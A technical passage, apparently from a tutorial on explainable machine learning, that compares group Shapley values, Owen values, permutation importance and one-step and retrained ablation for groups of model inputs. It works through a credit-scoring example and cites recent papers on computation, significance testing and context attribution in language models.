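SHAP values can be positive or negative, so an analyst who sums them has to decide whether to keep the signs. Suppose two inputs in a group contribute +5 and −4. The signed total is 1, the group's net effect on the score. The unsigned total is 9, which measures how much the inputs move the score in either direction. Only the signed total preserves efficiency, because unsigned totals can add up to far more than the difference between the prediction and the reference value.

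Unsigned totals also grow with the number of inputs. Most inputs have at least a small nonzero SHAP value because of chance patterns in the training data or estimation error, and absolute values can't cancel when added. A hundred nearly useless columns at 0.01 each total 1.0, as much as one important column at 1.0. Ranking data sources by unsigned totals therefore partly reflects how many columns each source has.

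Averaging over a group's inputs creates the opposite problem. *GRASP* (2026), a method for choosing groups of inputs in medical prediction, scores each group by the mean of its members' average absolute SHAP values. If one member scores 1 and 99 members score 0, the group scores 0.01. A group Shapley value avoids both distortions because it doesn't add or average members' scores. Adding columns that the model ignores to a group leaves its value unchanged, at least when absent inputs are replaced with a fixed baseline or draws from the overall distribution.

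Useless columns can also affect the model itself. Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, trained neural networks on protein and metabolite measurements from virus-infected lung cells. They then retrained the networks with as many as 4,000 columns of random noise added to the metabolite data. As they added more noise, the SHAP ranking of the real metabolites drifted further from the original, and the top metabolites tended to fall behind the protein inputs. The retrained networks may have used some of the noise, in which case the changed rankings correctly reflected a change in the models. Rankings also varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, so a ranking from a single run is weak evidence about the biology.

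### The cost of computing the values

An exact calculation needs the score for every combination of groups. With G groups and a fixed baseline, that takes 2^G runs of the model if the analyst stores and reuses the scores, or 32 runs for five groups. Using 100 replacement records instead of a fixed baseline raises this to about 3,200 runs. Most analyses of data sources involve few enough groups for an exact calculation, and *shapr* accepts a list of groups directly.

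When there are too many groups for that, the analyst can sample random orders and average the changes. The values from each order add up to the right total, so the averages do too. Halving the random error takes about four times as many orders. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) points out that random orders often pass through the same combinations, so storing scores is worthwhile here too.

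Pairing each order with its reverse makes sampling more efficient. In the running example, the order A, B, C gives changes of 1, 1 and 20 for A, B and C, and the reverse order gives 11, 11 and 0. Their averages are 6, 6 and 10, which are the exact Shapley values. Two orders are enough here because each interaction involves only two groups and is credited entirely to the one added later, so reversing the order gives it to the other group. With interactions among three or more groups, one pair is generally not enough. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves accuracy results for interactions of at most two players in the sampling version of KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear regression to the scores of sampled combinations.

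For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values without evaluating every combination of inputs. According to Sarpong and Commey, its running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves and D the depth. For 500 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 5, that is 400,000, whereas 50 inputs have about 10¹⁵ combinations. TreeSHAP has a path-based version and a slower version that draws from the overall distribution. The slower version averages over a set of background records, and in the standard *shap* package the computation it needs grows with the number of explained cases times the number of background records. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) reports that the package uses at most 100 background records, and introduces an algorithm, WOODELF, whose computation grows with the sum of the two numbers instead. For 10,000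 applicants and 1,000 background records, the product is 10 million and the sum is 11,000. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) extends the algorithm to deeper trees.

TreeSHAP returns values for single inputs. Adding up the values in a group gives summed SHAP, which is not the same quantity as the group's Shapley value, even when the single-input values are exact. With ten groups or fewer, it is usually better to compute the group Shapley values directly than to sum TreeSHAP values.

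### Nested values for groups and their members

A credit officer may want a value for the whole bureau record and for each field in it. Owen values provide both. They use the same averaging as Shapley values but count only the orders in which the members of each group come one after another. In the product of three inputs with the groups {1, 2} and {3}, this rules out the two orders that put input 3 in the middle. In the other four, input 3 comes last twice, and inputs 1 and 2 once each. Input 3 therefore has an Owen value of 1/2, and inputs 1 and 2 have 1/4 each, which add up to their group's Shapley value.

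This agreement between the two levels holds in general, which makes Owen values useful when a group has many inputs. For example, *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) treats past electricity load as one group on equal terms with other inputs, such as the weather, and then divides that group's value among seven past days.

Owen values also require fewer runs. Twenty inputs have 1,048,576 combinations, but if they form five groups of four, Mei and Lin's bound is 1,152. Mei and Lin stress that the saving comes from using a different rule, not from computing ordinary Shapley values faster. The individual values will usually differ from ordinary Shapley values, so the grouping needs its own justification.

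The *shap* package computes nested values through a tree of inputs, which may have many levels. According to SHAP's documentation, the computation grows only with the square of the number of inputs if the tree is balanced. Trees from automatic clustering usually split in two at each level, which can change the group totals. For example, if the score is the product of three groups, a tree that first joins A with B gives C a value of 1/2, instead of the 1/3 each group gets when all three are on the same level. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* shows how to supply a hierarchy by hand, which is safer when the groups represent data sources.

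### Averaging over many cases

Researchers often turn SHAP into a global measure by averaging absolute values over many cases. Without the absolute values, a group that adds 3 points for half of the applicants and subtracts 3 for the rest would average zero. For groups, it also matters whether the inputs' contributions are added before or after taking absolute values. If a group's two inputs contribute +5 and −4 in every case, averaging the absolute value of the group's total gives 1, while averaging each input's absolute value and then adding gives 9. The first procedure is the right one for a group's net effect, and it is best applied to group Shapley values.

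People then use these averages to decide which inputs matter, and sometimes to drop those with low values. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, prove that this can fail, because an input can have a SHAP value of exactly zero in every case that occurs even though the model's output clearly depends on it. Their main example is a function of two inputs whose data lie on a ring. They found it with linear programming, which works because SHAP values are linear in the function's outputs.

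A smaller example shows the mechanism. Suppose the score is x₁ × (1 − 4x₂²) and the inputs (x₁, x₂) take only four pairs of values, all equally often: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The average score over these four cases is 0. When x₂ is 0, the score equals x₁, so changing x₁ from −1 to 1 moves the score from −1 to 1.

For the case (1, 0), there are two orders to consider, with draws from the overall distribution:

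- **x₁ comes in first.** x₂ is still missing, so its value comes from the data. It is 0 half of the time, giving a score of 1, and 1 or −1 the other half, giving a score of −3. The average is −1, so x₁ lowers the score from 0 to −1.
- **x₁ comes in second.** With x₂ known to be 0 and x₁ missing, the average score is 0. Adding x₁ raises it to 1.

The two changes are −1 and +1, so the SHAP value of x₁ is 0. By symmetry, it is also 0 for (−1, 0). In the remaining two cases, x₁ is 0 and has no effect in either order. The average absolute SHAP value of x₁ is therefore 0, even though x₁ alone determines the score in half of the cases and the score is 0 in the others. The −3 that cancels the real effect comes from combinations such as (1, 1), which never occur.

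To fix this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues also compute SHAP values for those combinations. They define the extended distribution, in which each input varies as it does in the data but independently of the others. They prove that if an input's SHAP value is zero everywhere in this distribution's range, the function does not depend on that input anywhere in the range. In practice, the analyst shuffles each column of the data separately, computes SHAP values on the shuffled data and averages their absolute values. In the small example, both inputs are nonzero in a quarter of the shuffled cases. In those cases x₁ has a SHAP value of 2 or −2, so its average absolute SHAP value becomes 0.5 instead of 0.

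They also prove a version for small, nonzero values. If a model with d inputs returns scores between 0 and 1, and an input's average absolute SHAP value on the extended distribution is at most ε, some function that ignores the input approximates the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. A similar bound, with an extra term for sampling error, holds for KernelSHAP on shuffled data, even if KernelSHAP approximates the true Shapley values poorly. The proofs cover any measurable function, so the results should also apply to groups if the analyst shuffles each group's columns together and sets d to the number of groups.

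The bound is loose. A constant score of 0.5 already matches any such model with a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so the theorem is informative only if ε is below 0.25/d², which is 0.0025 for ten inputs, 0.0001 for fifty and 0.01 for five groups. A small value on shuffled data justifies dropping an input, but a large value doesn't justify keeping it, because it may come entirely from combinations that never occur. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say there are better methods for eliminating inputs, and present theirs as a correction for people who already use SHAP to do so. They constructed their counterexamples deliberately, and it is unknown how often SHAP values miss a dependence this way in ordinary trained models.

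## Measuring the permutation importance of groups

Averaged SHAP values measure how far a group moves the score, but not whether it moves the score closer to the truth. Permutation importance does measure this, because it uses the loss.

### From random forests to any model

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced permutation importance to find out which inputs a forest of decision trees relied on. Each tree learns from a random sample of the training cases, which leaves some cases out. For each tree, Breiman shuffled one input among the cases that tree had not seen and ran them down the tree, then let the trees vote on each case. The input's importance was the percentage by which the misclassification rate rose. In a dataset of 435 members of the US Congress, with their votes on 16 issues as inputs and their party as the outcome, shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the misclassification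 rate.

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2014) extended permutation importance to groups of inputs in *Grouped variable importance with random forests and application to multiple functional data*. They wanted to know which flight parameters predict long landings. Each parameter is a curve over time, which they converted into many coefficients, so they treated each parameter's coefficients as a group. Fisher and colleagues later shuffled the inputs to the model as a whole instead of those to each tree, so their version works for any model that returns predictions.

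### Definition and procedure

For a group g, the definition is

importance(g) = average of L(y, f(x′_g, x_rest)) − average of L(y, f(x_g, x_rest))

Here L is the loss, f the fixed model and y the outcome. x_g stands for the case's own values in the group and x_rest for its other inputs. x′_g stands for the group's values from an unrelated case. With n cases and m random shuffles, Au and colleagues estimate this as

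importance(g) ≈ 1/(n × m) × sum over i and k of [ L(yᵢ, f(x_g of case τₖ(i), x_rest of case i)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

where τₖ(i) is the case whose values case i receives in shuffle k. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take cases with known outcomes that the model did not see in training, and compute the average loss.
2. Draw one random reordering of the cases and apply it to every column in the group. Leave the other columns and the outcomes in place.
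3. Run the same model on the altered cases and subtract the original average loss from the new one.
4. Restore the data, repeat steps 2 and 3 with new reorderings, and report the mean and the spread of the results.

Ten groups with 20 shuffles each take 200 runs over the test data, plus one run on the original data.

An analyst can also avoid random shuffles. Fisher and colleagues replace the group's values in each case with those from every other case in turn, which takes 999,000 predictions for 1,000 cases. They also describe a method that takes only 1,000 predictions, in which the cases are split into two halves and the group's values are swapped between them. Ordinary shuffling biases the estimate towards zero because, on average, one case in each shuffle keeps its own values. With 1,000 cases, this lowers the estimate by only 0.1%.

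### Why the columns must move together

Suppose the bureau record has one column for the number of open accounts and another for the number in arrears. If the analyst shuffles the columns separately, an applicant may end up with two open accounts and five in arrears. Reordering both columns in the same way prevents this. Gregorutti and colleagues explain that the shared reordering leaves the joint distribution within the group unchanged but breaks the group's links to the outcome and to all other inputs. Breaking the links to other groups also creates the impossible cases described earlier.

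Shuffling single columns and adding up the results is not a substitute for shuffling the whole group together. *From Counting Stations to City-Wide Estimates* (2024), which extrapolates bicycle traffic from counting stations to a whole city, explains that the model can still use the group's other columns while one is shuffled.

The sum of the columns' individual importances can be higher or lower than the importance of the group. Gregorutti and colleagues prove that if the model is the true regression function and the group enters it as a separate additive term, the group's importance under squared error is twice the variance of that term. Suppose the group is two columns that the model adds together, each with a variance of 1. Each column has an importance of 2, so the sum is 4 whatever the correlation r between them. The group's importance is 4 + 4r, which equals the sum when r is 0 and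 rises to 7.6 when r is 0.9. When r is −0.9, it is only 0.4, because the columns nearly cancel.

When comparing groups of different sizes, Gregorutti and colleagues divide each group's importance by its number of columns. This suits their purpose of selecting a small set of inputs. It is unsuitable for comparing how much a model relies on different data sources, for the same reason that averaging SHAP values within a group is unsuitable.

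### The running example under two losses

To apply the measure to the running example, imagine a population of applicants in which each of the groups A, B and C is present with probability one half, independently of the others. Let the true label be the model's own output. The original loss is then zero, and the importance reflects only how much shuffling changes the output. (Fisher and colleagues' ratio of losses is undefined here, because it would divide by zero.)

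We first measure importance by squared error on the score, which is (A + B)(1 + 10C). Shuffling A changes its value for half of the applicants. Changing A moves the score by 1 if C is missing and by 11 if C is present, so the average squared change is (1 + 121)/2 = 61. The importance of A is half of that, 30.5, and B has the same importance by symmetry. Changing C moves the score by 0, 10 or 20, depending on whether neither, one or both of A and B are present. These cases have probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the average squared change is 150 and the importance of C is half of that, 75.

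If we now count an error only when the decision changes, A and B each have an importance of 0.25. A affects the decision only when B is missing, which is true of half of the applicants, and shuffling changes A for half of those. C has an importance of 0, because the score is at least 1 whenever A or B is present, with or without C.

The choice of loss thus reverses the ranking. C is the most important group under squared error but has no importance for the decision. A lender that sets interest rates by the score should use the squared-error ranking, and one that only approves or denies loans should use the ranking for the decision. A group's permutation importance is therefore hard to interpret unless the loss is reported with it.

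Decision error is coarse because it changes only when a decision changes. According to SAS's software documentation, *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman and his colleague Cutler stopped using misclassification as the loss in 2003 because it was too volatile with many variables. They recommended the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class. They called this the margin too, but it is measured from the true class rather than the current decision, so it is negative when the model is wrong. This margin makes the estimates steadier, but it can also rank a group highly when that group never changes a decision. Reporting a continuous loss alongside the decision error is therefore sensible.

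### Conditional, group-only and retrained versions

Several variants of permutation importance answer different questions. These are their values in the running example, assuming that retraining produces the best possible model for each loss:

| Version | Squared error (A, B, C) | Decision error (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 30.5, 30.5, 75 | 0.25, 0.25, 0 |
| Conditional | 30.5, 30.5, 75 | 0.25, 0.25, 0 |
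| Group-only | 18, 18, 50 | 0.125, 0.125, 0 |
| Retrained ablation | 15.25, 15.25, 37.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0 |

**Conditional permutation importance** measures how much a model's accuracy depends on information that only a given group of inputs provides. The analyst shuffles the group's values only among cases with the same values for all other inputs. Fisher and colleagues give the example of predicting promotions from age and wealth, which are correlated. Shuffling wealth among people of the same age shows how much the model relies on information in wealth that age doesn't provide.

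Exact matches are rare in most data. One alternative from Fisher and colleagues is to predict the group's values from the other inputs, shuffle only the prediction errors across cases and add them back to the predictions. This is valid if the errors have the same distribution whatever values the other inputs take. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) describes R software that offers several other ways to draw the values and lets the analyst choose which inputs to hold fixed. Holding none fixed gives ordinary permutation importance, and holding all the others fixed gives the conditional version.

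In the running example the groups are independent, so ordinary and conditional importance agree. If A and B were always equal, the ordinary importance of A under squared error would still be 30.5, but its conditional importance would be 0, because B would determine A's value. That zero could mislead an engineer, as with the tax record and the salary payments, because the score would still change if A failed alone.

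**Group-only permutation importance** measures how much a group helps the model when all other inputs are shuffled. Au and colleagues first shuffle all inputs together, then shuffle all except the group, and take the difference in loss. In the running example, the average squared error is 111 when everything is shuffled and 93 when A is left intact, so A's group-only importance is 18. This is less than A's ordinary importance of 30.5 because much of A's effect depends on C, which is also shuffled.

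Au and colleagues also apply the Shapley formula to these losses, averaging each group's contribution over all the orders in which the groups could be restored. In the running example, A and B get 24.25 each and C gets 62.5, which add up to the 111. These values are shares of the model's performance, not of a single prediction.

**Retrained ablation**, also called leave-one-group-out importance, measures how much performance would suffer if the group were unavailable when building a new model:

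retrained importance(g) = average loss of the model trained without g − average loss of the model trained with all groups

Au and colleagues recommend averaging this over several splits into training and test data. With ten groups and 25 splits, this requires training 275 models, eleven for each split, including one with all groups. They also define the reverse, leave-one-group-in importance, which compares a model trained on only one group with a model that always predicts the average. This could help a hospital choose among several measuring devices when it can afford only one.

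Under squared error, the retrained values in the table are exactly half of the permutation values. Shuffling replaces the true value with one from another row, so the error includes the randomness of both. A retrained model predicts the average over the missing values, so its error includes only the randomness of the true value. Whenever the original model is the best possible predictor, the retrained values are also half of the conditional permutation values, but not necessarily half of the ordinary permutation values when groups are dependent.

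Permutation importance and retraining can rank variables differently, as Breiman's diabetes data show. Variable 2 had the highest permutation importance, followed by variable 8 and then variable 6. A forest trained on variable 2 alone had an error of 29.7%. Adding variable 8 reduced the error only to 29.4%, whereas adding variable 6 reduced it to 26.4%. The full forest relied on variable 8, but variable 8 added little to variable 2 because the two carry some of the same information.

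### What the average hides

In the earlier example, bureau data mattered only for the 2% of applicants with an old default on file. Shuffling it can lower accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, because the decisions for the other 98% don't change. This limit is the same however much the errors harm the people affected.

The measured drop in accuracy can be even smaller, because shuffling also corrects some mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants would get a different decision if their bureau record changed, and the model is right about 16 of those 20. If shuffling reverses all 20 decisions, 16 become wrong and 4 become right, so accuracy falls by 1.2 percentage points. If the model had been right about only 10 of them, the importance would be zero. Comparing the shuffled decisions with the model's original ones, as in the running example, avoids this cancellation and gives 2% in both cases.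 It also works for applicants whose outcomes are not yet known.

Groups can also look unimportant because they hardly vary. Fisher and colleagues point out that if every patient in a dataset received a treatment, shuffling the treatment column changes nothing, so the model appears not to rely on it. The same happens with a data source that almost never fails. If C in the running example is present for 99% of applicants instead of half, its importance under squared error drops from 75 to about 3, and A's rises from 30.5 to about 60. C then ranks far below A, although losing C still takes an applicant with all three groups from 22 points to 2. If A and B are also present 99% of the time, shuffling A changes only about 0.02% of decisions.

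Permutation importance has a serious limitation when used to plan for outages. It weights each event by how often shuffling produces it in the test data, and a total failure of a data source may never occur in that data.

*On Grouping and Partitioning Approaches in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Herbinger, 2023) illustrates how much detail averages lose with a random forest that predicts survival on the *Titanic*. For a 19-year-old woman in first class, the prediction was high at every age substituted for her own. For a 22-year-old man in third class, it was much lower and rose strongly only when his age was changed to a child's. The average curve for all 891 passengers represented many of them badly because the effect of age depended on their other characteristics.

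As a precaution, the analyst can keep the individual terms of the estimate as well as their mean, which takes little extra effort. The analyst can then report the share of cases whose decision changed and compute the importance separately for subgroups, such as applicants with an old default on file. It is best to choose the subgroups in advance, because a search through enough of them will always find one with a large value.

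### Training data or test data

Breiman measured importance on cases not used to train each tree, and most later procedures also use held-out data. Fisher and colleagues show that using the training data is feasible if the sample is large enough and the class of models is not too complex. But they describe the confidence intervals from their theory as too wide to be practical, so their result is a weak reason not to use held-out data.

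As an extreme example, suppose a model has memorized the outcome of every training case by its randomly assigned customer number. Shuffling the customer numbers in the training data raises the loss sharply, so the number looks valuable. In new data the number doesn't predict the outcome, so shuffling it leaves the average loss about the same. This near-zero importance correctly shows that the number doesn't help on new cases, but it might wrongly suggest that the model doesn't use it. The model's output for a new applicant can still change completely with the number. Comparing the outputs before and after shuffling, without using the outcomes, would reveal this dependence.

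Cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves as the test set once, makes better use of a small dataset. *From Counting Stations to City-Wide Estimates* uses it, shuffling each group several times in every test set and averaging over the splits. However, each split requires training a new model, so the average describes the training procedure rather than the model that is later deployed.

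### Uncertainty and significance tests

The spread across shuffles measures only the randomness of the shuffling. In the example with 1,000 applicants, if every shuffle reverses the same 20 decisions, the spread is zero and the importance is always 1.2 points. Another 1,000 applicants would contain a different number of such cases. This sampling variation gives the importance a standard error of about 0.45 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 2.1 points. Narrowing the interval requires more test cases rather than more shuffles.

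Burk and colleagues distinguish between conclusions about one fixed model, the learning method that produced it, and the true relationship in the population. For a fixed model, a paired test on the case-by-case differences in loss is enough, and this is the relevant test for a deployed system.

Conclusions about the learning method require several training runs on different splits. These splits share many cases, so an ordinary t-test overstates the certainty. The usual correction replaces the variance of the mean, s²/k, with s² × (1/k + n_test/n_train), where s² is the variance across the k splits. Burk and colleagues report a recommendation of 25 splits that each use 90% of the data for training. With these settings, the correction almost doubles the standard error. Their software warns users who run fewer than 10 splits.

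Testing many groups also raises the risk of false positives, since one in 20 useless groups will on average pass a test at the 5% level by chance. To confirm a finding, Burk and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni-Holm correction, which limits the chance of even one false positive. For exploration, they think it is often enough to limit the expected share of false positives among the groups that pass, for instance with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

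A large test set may not help much with conclusions about the population. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) show in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* that the error in retrained importance depends mainly on how much worse the trained models are than the best possible predictor. Averaging the importances from many imperfect models doesn't remove that error. They get more accurate estimates by averaging the models' predictions first and then measuring the importance of the combined model, and they checked this on protein data from the UK Biobank. This approach suits a biologist looking for drug targets, but not a bank studying a loan model already in service.

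Paillard and colleagues also dismiss ordinary permutation importance as a heuristic that doesn't converge to a meaningful property of the population. The criticism is fair if the goal is to learn about the population, but for a fixed model the loss after shuffling is well defined, and Fisher and colleagues' estimators of it are unbiased.

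## Removing one group from one case

The engineer with the broken bureau feed can use one-step ablation to find out what will happen to one particular application. Permutation importance can't be used for this because it averages over many applicants.

### Calculating the drop

Cenacchi and colleagues define the one-step drop as a difference between two margins:

drop(g) = margin with all groups present − margin after removing g

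The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the intact case and record the decision and its margin.
2. Replace every column in one group according to the removal rule, and leave the other columns alone.
3. Run the same model again, compute the margin of the original decision and subtract it from the first margin.
4. Restore the group and repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next one.

With a fixed baseline, removing each of G groups separately takes G + 1 runs of the model (forward passes). Ten groups take 11 runs, compared with 1,024 for exact group Shapley values. If the analyst instead replaces each group with draws from 100 past applicants, ten groups take 1,001 runs.

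In step 3, the analyst should still measure the margin of the original decision, even if removing the group reverses it. Suppose an applicant's log-odds are 2 above the approval threshold, and removing a group takes them to 3 below it. The margin goes from 2 to −3, so the drop is 5. If the analyst ignores which side of the threshold the log-odds are on, the second margin is 3 and the drop is −1, which wrongly suggests that the removal strengthened the decision. Taken literally, the formula in Cenacchi and colleagues has this problem, because it measures the margin for whichever class the model currently predicts.

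### Earlier uses of the idea

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008), in *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances*, explained a prediction by measuring how much it changes when one input is withheld from the model. According to *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018), the method replaces the input with each of its possible values in turn, rather than with a fixed baseline, and averages the predictions, giving common values more weight.

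*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes a similar method for images, which covers parts of an image with a grey square and monitors the classifier's output to find out whether the classifier has located the object or is relying on the background. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) points out that a network is unlikely to change its prediction because one pixel is unknown, which is a good argument for removing inputs in groups.

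Li, Monroe and Jurafsky erased one word at a time from sentences in film reviews (*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, 2016). The current equivalent for language models is the leave-one-out test, in which the analyst deletes one passage from the model's input and measures how much less likely its answer becomes. Even one run per passage takes a lot of compute when the context is long, so *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out values.

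A leave-one-out drop is weak evidence of where an answer came from. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether deletion can distinguish claims a model took from a passage and claims it already knew from training. Across six models, leave-one-out reached an AUC of only 0.541 to 0.667, where 0.5 is chance. On the one model where the two methods were compared, using 64 random deletions per claim did no better, scoring 0.507 against 0.541 for leave-one-out. The suggested reason is that deleting a passage weakens the support for every candidate answer at once.

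### What to record besides the drop

These are the results for the running example, in which the lender approves any score of at least 1:

| Group removed | Score | Drop | Remaining margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | – | 21 | Approve |
| A | 11 | 11 | 10 | Approve |
| B | 11 | 11 | 10 | Approve |
| C | 2 | 20 | 1 | Approve |

No single removal changes the decision. The drops alone don't show this, because a drop of 20 changes the decision for an applicant with a margin of 19 but not for one with a margin of 21. The analyst should therefore record the remaining margin and the new decision next to every drop. The analyst can also divide each drop by the original margin to get the share of the margin lost. For this applicant, that share is 52% when A or B is removed and 95% when C is removed. A share above 100% means the decision has changed.

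A positive drop means the group supported the decision, whatever the decision was. For a denied applicant, the margin is the threshold minus the score, so a group that kept the score low has a positive drop.

When there are more than two possible decisions, the closest alternative is also worth recording. Suppose a model gives an application 5 points for approval, 3 for referral to a credit officer and 1 for denial. Removing one group changes the points to 5, 2 and 4. The margin has only fallen from 2 to 1, and the points for approval haven't changed, but the closest alternative is now denial instead of referral.

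### The drop as one term of the Shapley average

The Shapley formula includes a term for every set T of groups that could already be present when g joins. In one of these terms, T contains all the other groups. Its size is then G − 1, which makes its weight

(G − 1)! × 0! / G! = 1/G

The change it multiplies is the score with everything present minus the score without g. For an approved applicant this equals the one-step drop, because the threshold cancels when one margin is subtracted from the other. The group Shapley value is therefore

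φ(g) = drop(g)/G + the weighted changes from all smaller sets

In the running example, this term supplies 20/3 (about 6.67) of C's Shapley value of 10 and 11/3 (about 3.67) of A's value of 6. The rest comes from orders in which the group joins before at least one other group. Covert and colleagues describe removing individual inputs as an average that puts all its weight on a single contribution.

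A one-step drop is a term in the group's Shapley value only if both calculations use the same removal rule and the same output. For example, a drop in probability is not a term in a Shapley value computed on log-odds, and a drop measured with a fixed baseline is not a term in one computed with draws from past applicants. With several classes, the analyst has to compute the Shapley values on the margin between the predicted class and its closest alternative. That alternative can change from one combination of groups to another, so Shapley values for the predicted class's score won't match the drop in margin.

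The drop is the right measure for the loss of exactly one group, provided that the removal rule imitates the outage, because it is the model's actual response to that event without averaging over others. The drop from losing A is 11 points if C is present and 1 point if C is absent, so A's Shapley value of 6 does not match any change this applicant could experience.

The drops also don't show how much the score would fall if two groups were removed. They use only four of the eight rows in the table of scores: the row with all three groups and the three rows with one group missing. Adding two drops together can give the wrong answer. A and C have drops of 11 and 20, but removing both lowers the score by 21, not 31. The error can be extreme when groups are redundant, as the tax record and the salary payments were. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications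 using Game Theory*, illustrate this with "1 OR 1", where masking either value alone changes nothing. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) reports the same kind of failure when leave-one-out is used to choose passages of text.

The drops are also not shares of the prediction. In the running example they add up to 42, although the score is 22. Robnik-Šikonja gives a case with three inputs that are each 0 or 1, where the correct class depends on whether the number of ones is odd. A perfect model gives the correct class a probability of 1 when all three inputs are available and 0.5 when any are missing. Removing any one input therefore causes a drop of 0.5, and the three drops add up to 1.5, but the probability with all three inputs is only 0.5 higher than with none.

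An analyst can learn something about interactions by also measuring what each group adds when every other group is absent. For ten groups, both sets of measurements take 22 runs in total. In the running example, A and B each add 1 point and C adds none, compared with drops of 11, 11 and 20 when each is the only group removed. A difference between a group's two numbers proves that it interacts with other groups, but equal numbers don't rule out interactions, because those of opposite sign can cancel. If all interactions involve only two groups, as they do here, the midpoint of the two numbers is the exact Shapley value, which is 6 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C.

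### One-step and retrained ablation

One-step ablation keeps the trained model fixed, while retrained ablation trains a new model that can compensate for the missing group. Suppose A and B had always been equal among the lender's past applicants. A model trained without A could learn to count B twice, giving a score of 2B(1 + 10C). The applicant in the running example would still score 22, so the retrained drop would be 0. The one-step drop would still be 11, because the model in service still counts B only once when A is removed.

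Li and colleagues observed this in trained networks. Their models received each word as a list of 50 numbers (a GloVe vector). They set one number at a time to zero in the trained models and found that the 31st dominated across almost all of their language tasks. After they removed it and retrained, the 26th became dominant. Removing both and retraining did not reduce performance. The original models therefore relied heavily on a number that the task didn't require.

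*Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* (2022) compares retraining without an input to replacing that input with its mean in the existing model. It calls retraining the more accurate way to estimate how much the input contributes to the best possible prediction, as long as the type of model is flexible enough. For the engineer with the broken feed, retraining is the poorer approximation.

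Shapley values also have a retrained version. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) shows that, under squared error, this version is a weighted average of retrained-ablation scores over all the smaller sets of inputs. *Feature Importance* (2023) concludes that Shapley values offer little beyond retrained ablation, though they are much more complicated and require much more computation. That conclusion is about the importance of inputs in a population, so it is not a reason to skip Shapley values or tests of joint removal when studying one decision by a fixed model.

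A fixed model can partly compensate for a missing group if its developers prepared it for missing data. Li and colleagues found that importance was spread more evenly across the inputs when they trained with dropout, which blanks out random parts of a network during training. Covert and colleagues note that a model trained with gaps in its inputs learns to treat the replacement value as a sign of missing data rather than a real zero. If one-step ablation causes only a small drop in such a model, the model really can cope with losing that one group.

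### Negative drops

A negative drop means the margin grew when the group was removed. Suppose a lender approves an applicant despite two recent late payments in her bureau record. If the baseline is an average record, which is better than hers, replacing her record with it raises her score and the drop is negative. The bureau data was evidence against approval, so losing it wouldn't reverse the approval but would make the lender more confident than it should be. If the baseline were worse than her record, the drop could be positive.

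Negative values mean something different when the analyst measures error instead of the margin. Li and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct label, so a negative value meant that erasing a word improved the prediction. One such word was "bonehead", in a very favorable review that called a film "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". These values help identify words that lead a model toward the wrong label. If "bonehead" had caused the model to class that review as unfavorable, the margin drop from erasing it would have been positive, because the word supported the model's wrong decision.

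### Averaging drops over many cases

As with SHAP values, positive and negative drops cancel in a plain average. Averaging absolute drops prevents this but hides that a group raises the model's output in some cases and lowers it in others. Robnik-Šikonja keeps that information by adding up the evidence for and against each class separately.

Dividing each drop by a starting value before averaging can distort the result. Li and colleagues divided the change in the log-probability of the correct label by its original size. On that scale, a case scores 104 whether the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.35 or from 0.9999 to 0.990. The word "masterpiece" averaged 104 in their most accurate model and 3.3 in their least accurate one. Li and colleagues attribute such gaps to greater sensitivity to words that express sentiment, but some of the difference may come from more confident predictions. Dividing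 by the margin has the same weakness, because a few applicants close to the threshold can dominate the average.

The same average drop can change many decisions or none. Suppose removing a group of inputs lowers every applicant's margin by 0.5, and the average margin is 2. If every margin is 2, no decision changes. But if half of the margins are 0.4 and the other half are 3.6, half of the decisions change, even though the average is still 2.

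## Where the three measures agree and where they disagree

SHAP attribution, one-step ablation and permutation importance often rank the same groups differently. Usually each measure is correct, and the rankings differ because of some property of the model or the data. The three measures agree for one simple kind of model, and many disagreements arise when one of the conditions for that agreement is not met.

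### Additive scores

Suppose the score is a constant plus one contribution from each group:

score = c + h₁ + h₂ + … + h_G

Each contribution h_g depends only on the inputs in its own group. Suppose also that the groups are statistically independent and that removing a group replaces its contribution with the average over all cases. A mean baseline does this when each contribution is a weighted sum of the group's columns.

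Removing group g then lowers the score by the same amount whichever other groups are present, namely its contribution minus the average contribution. The Shapley value averages this change over all orders, and one-step ablation measures it once. For an approved applicant, the group Shapley value therefore equals the one-step drop. (For a denied applicant the two have opposite signs, because a lower score widens the margin.)

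Permutation importance takes a little more work. Let e be the model's error, meaning the outcome minus the score. Shuffling group g swaps its contribution h_g for the contribution h′_g of an unrelated case, so the error becomes e + h_g − h′_g. Squaring this, averaging over cases and subtracting the original loss gives

importance(g) = 2 × variance of h_g + 2 × covariance of e and h_g

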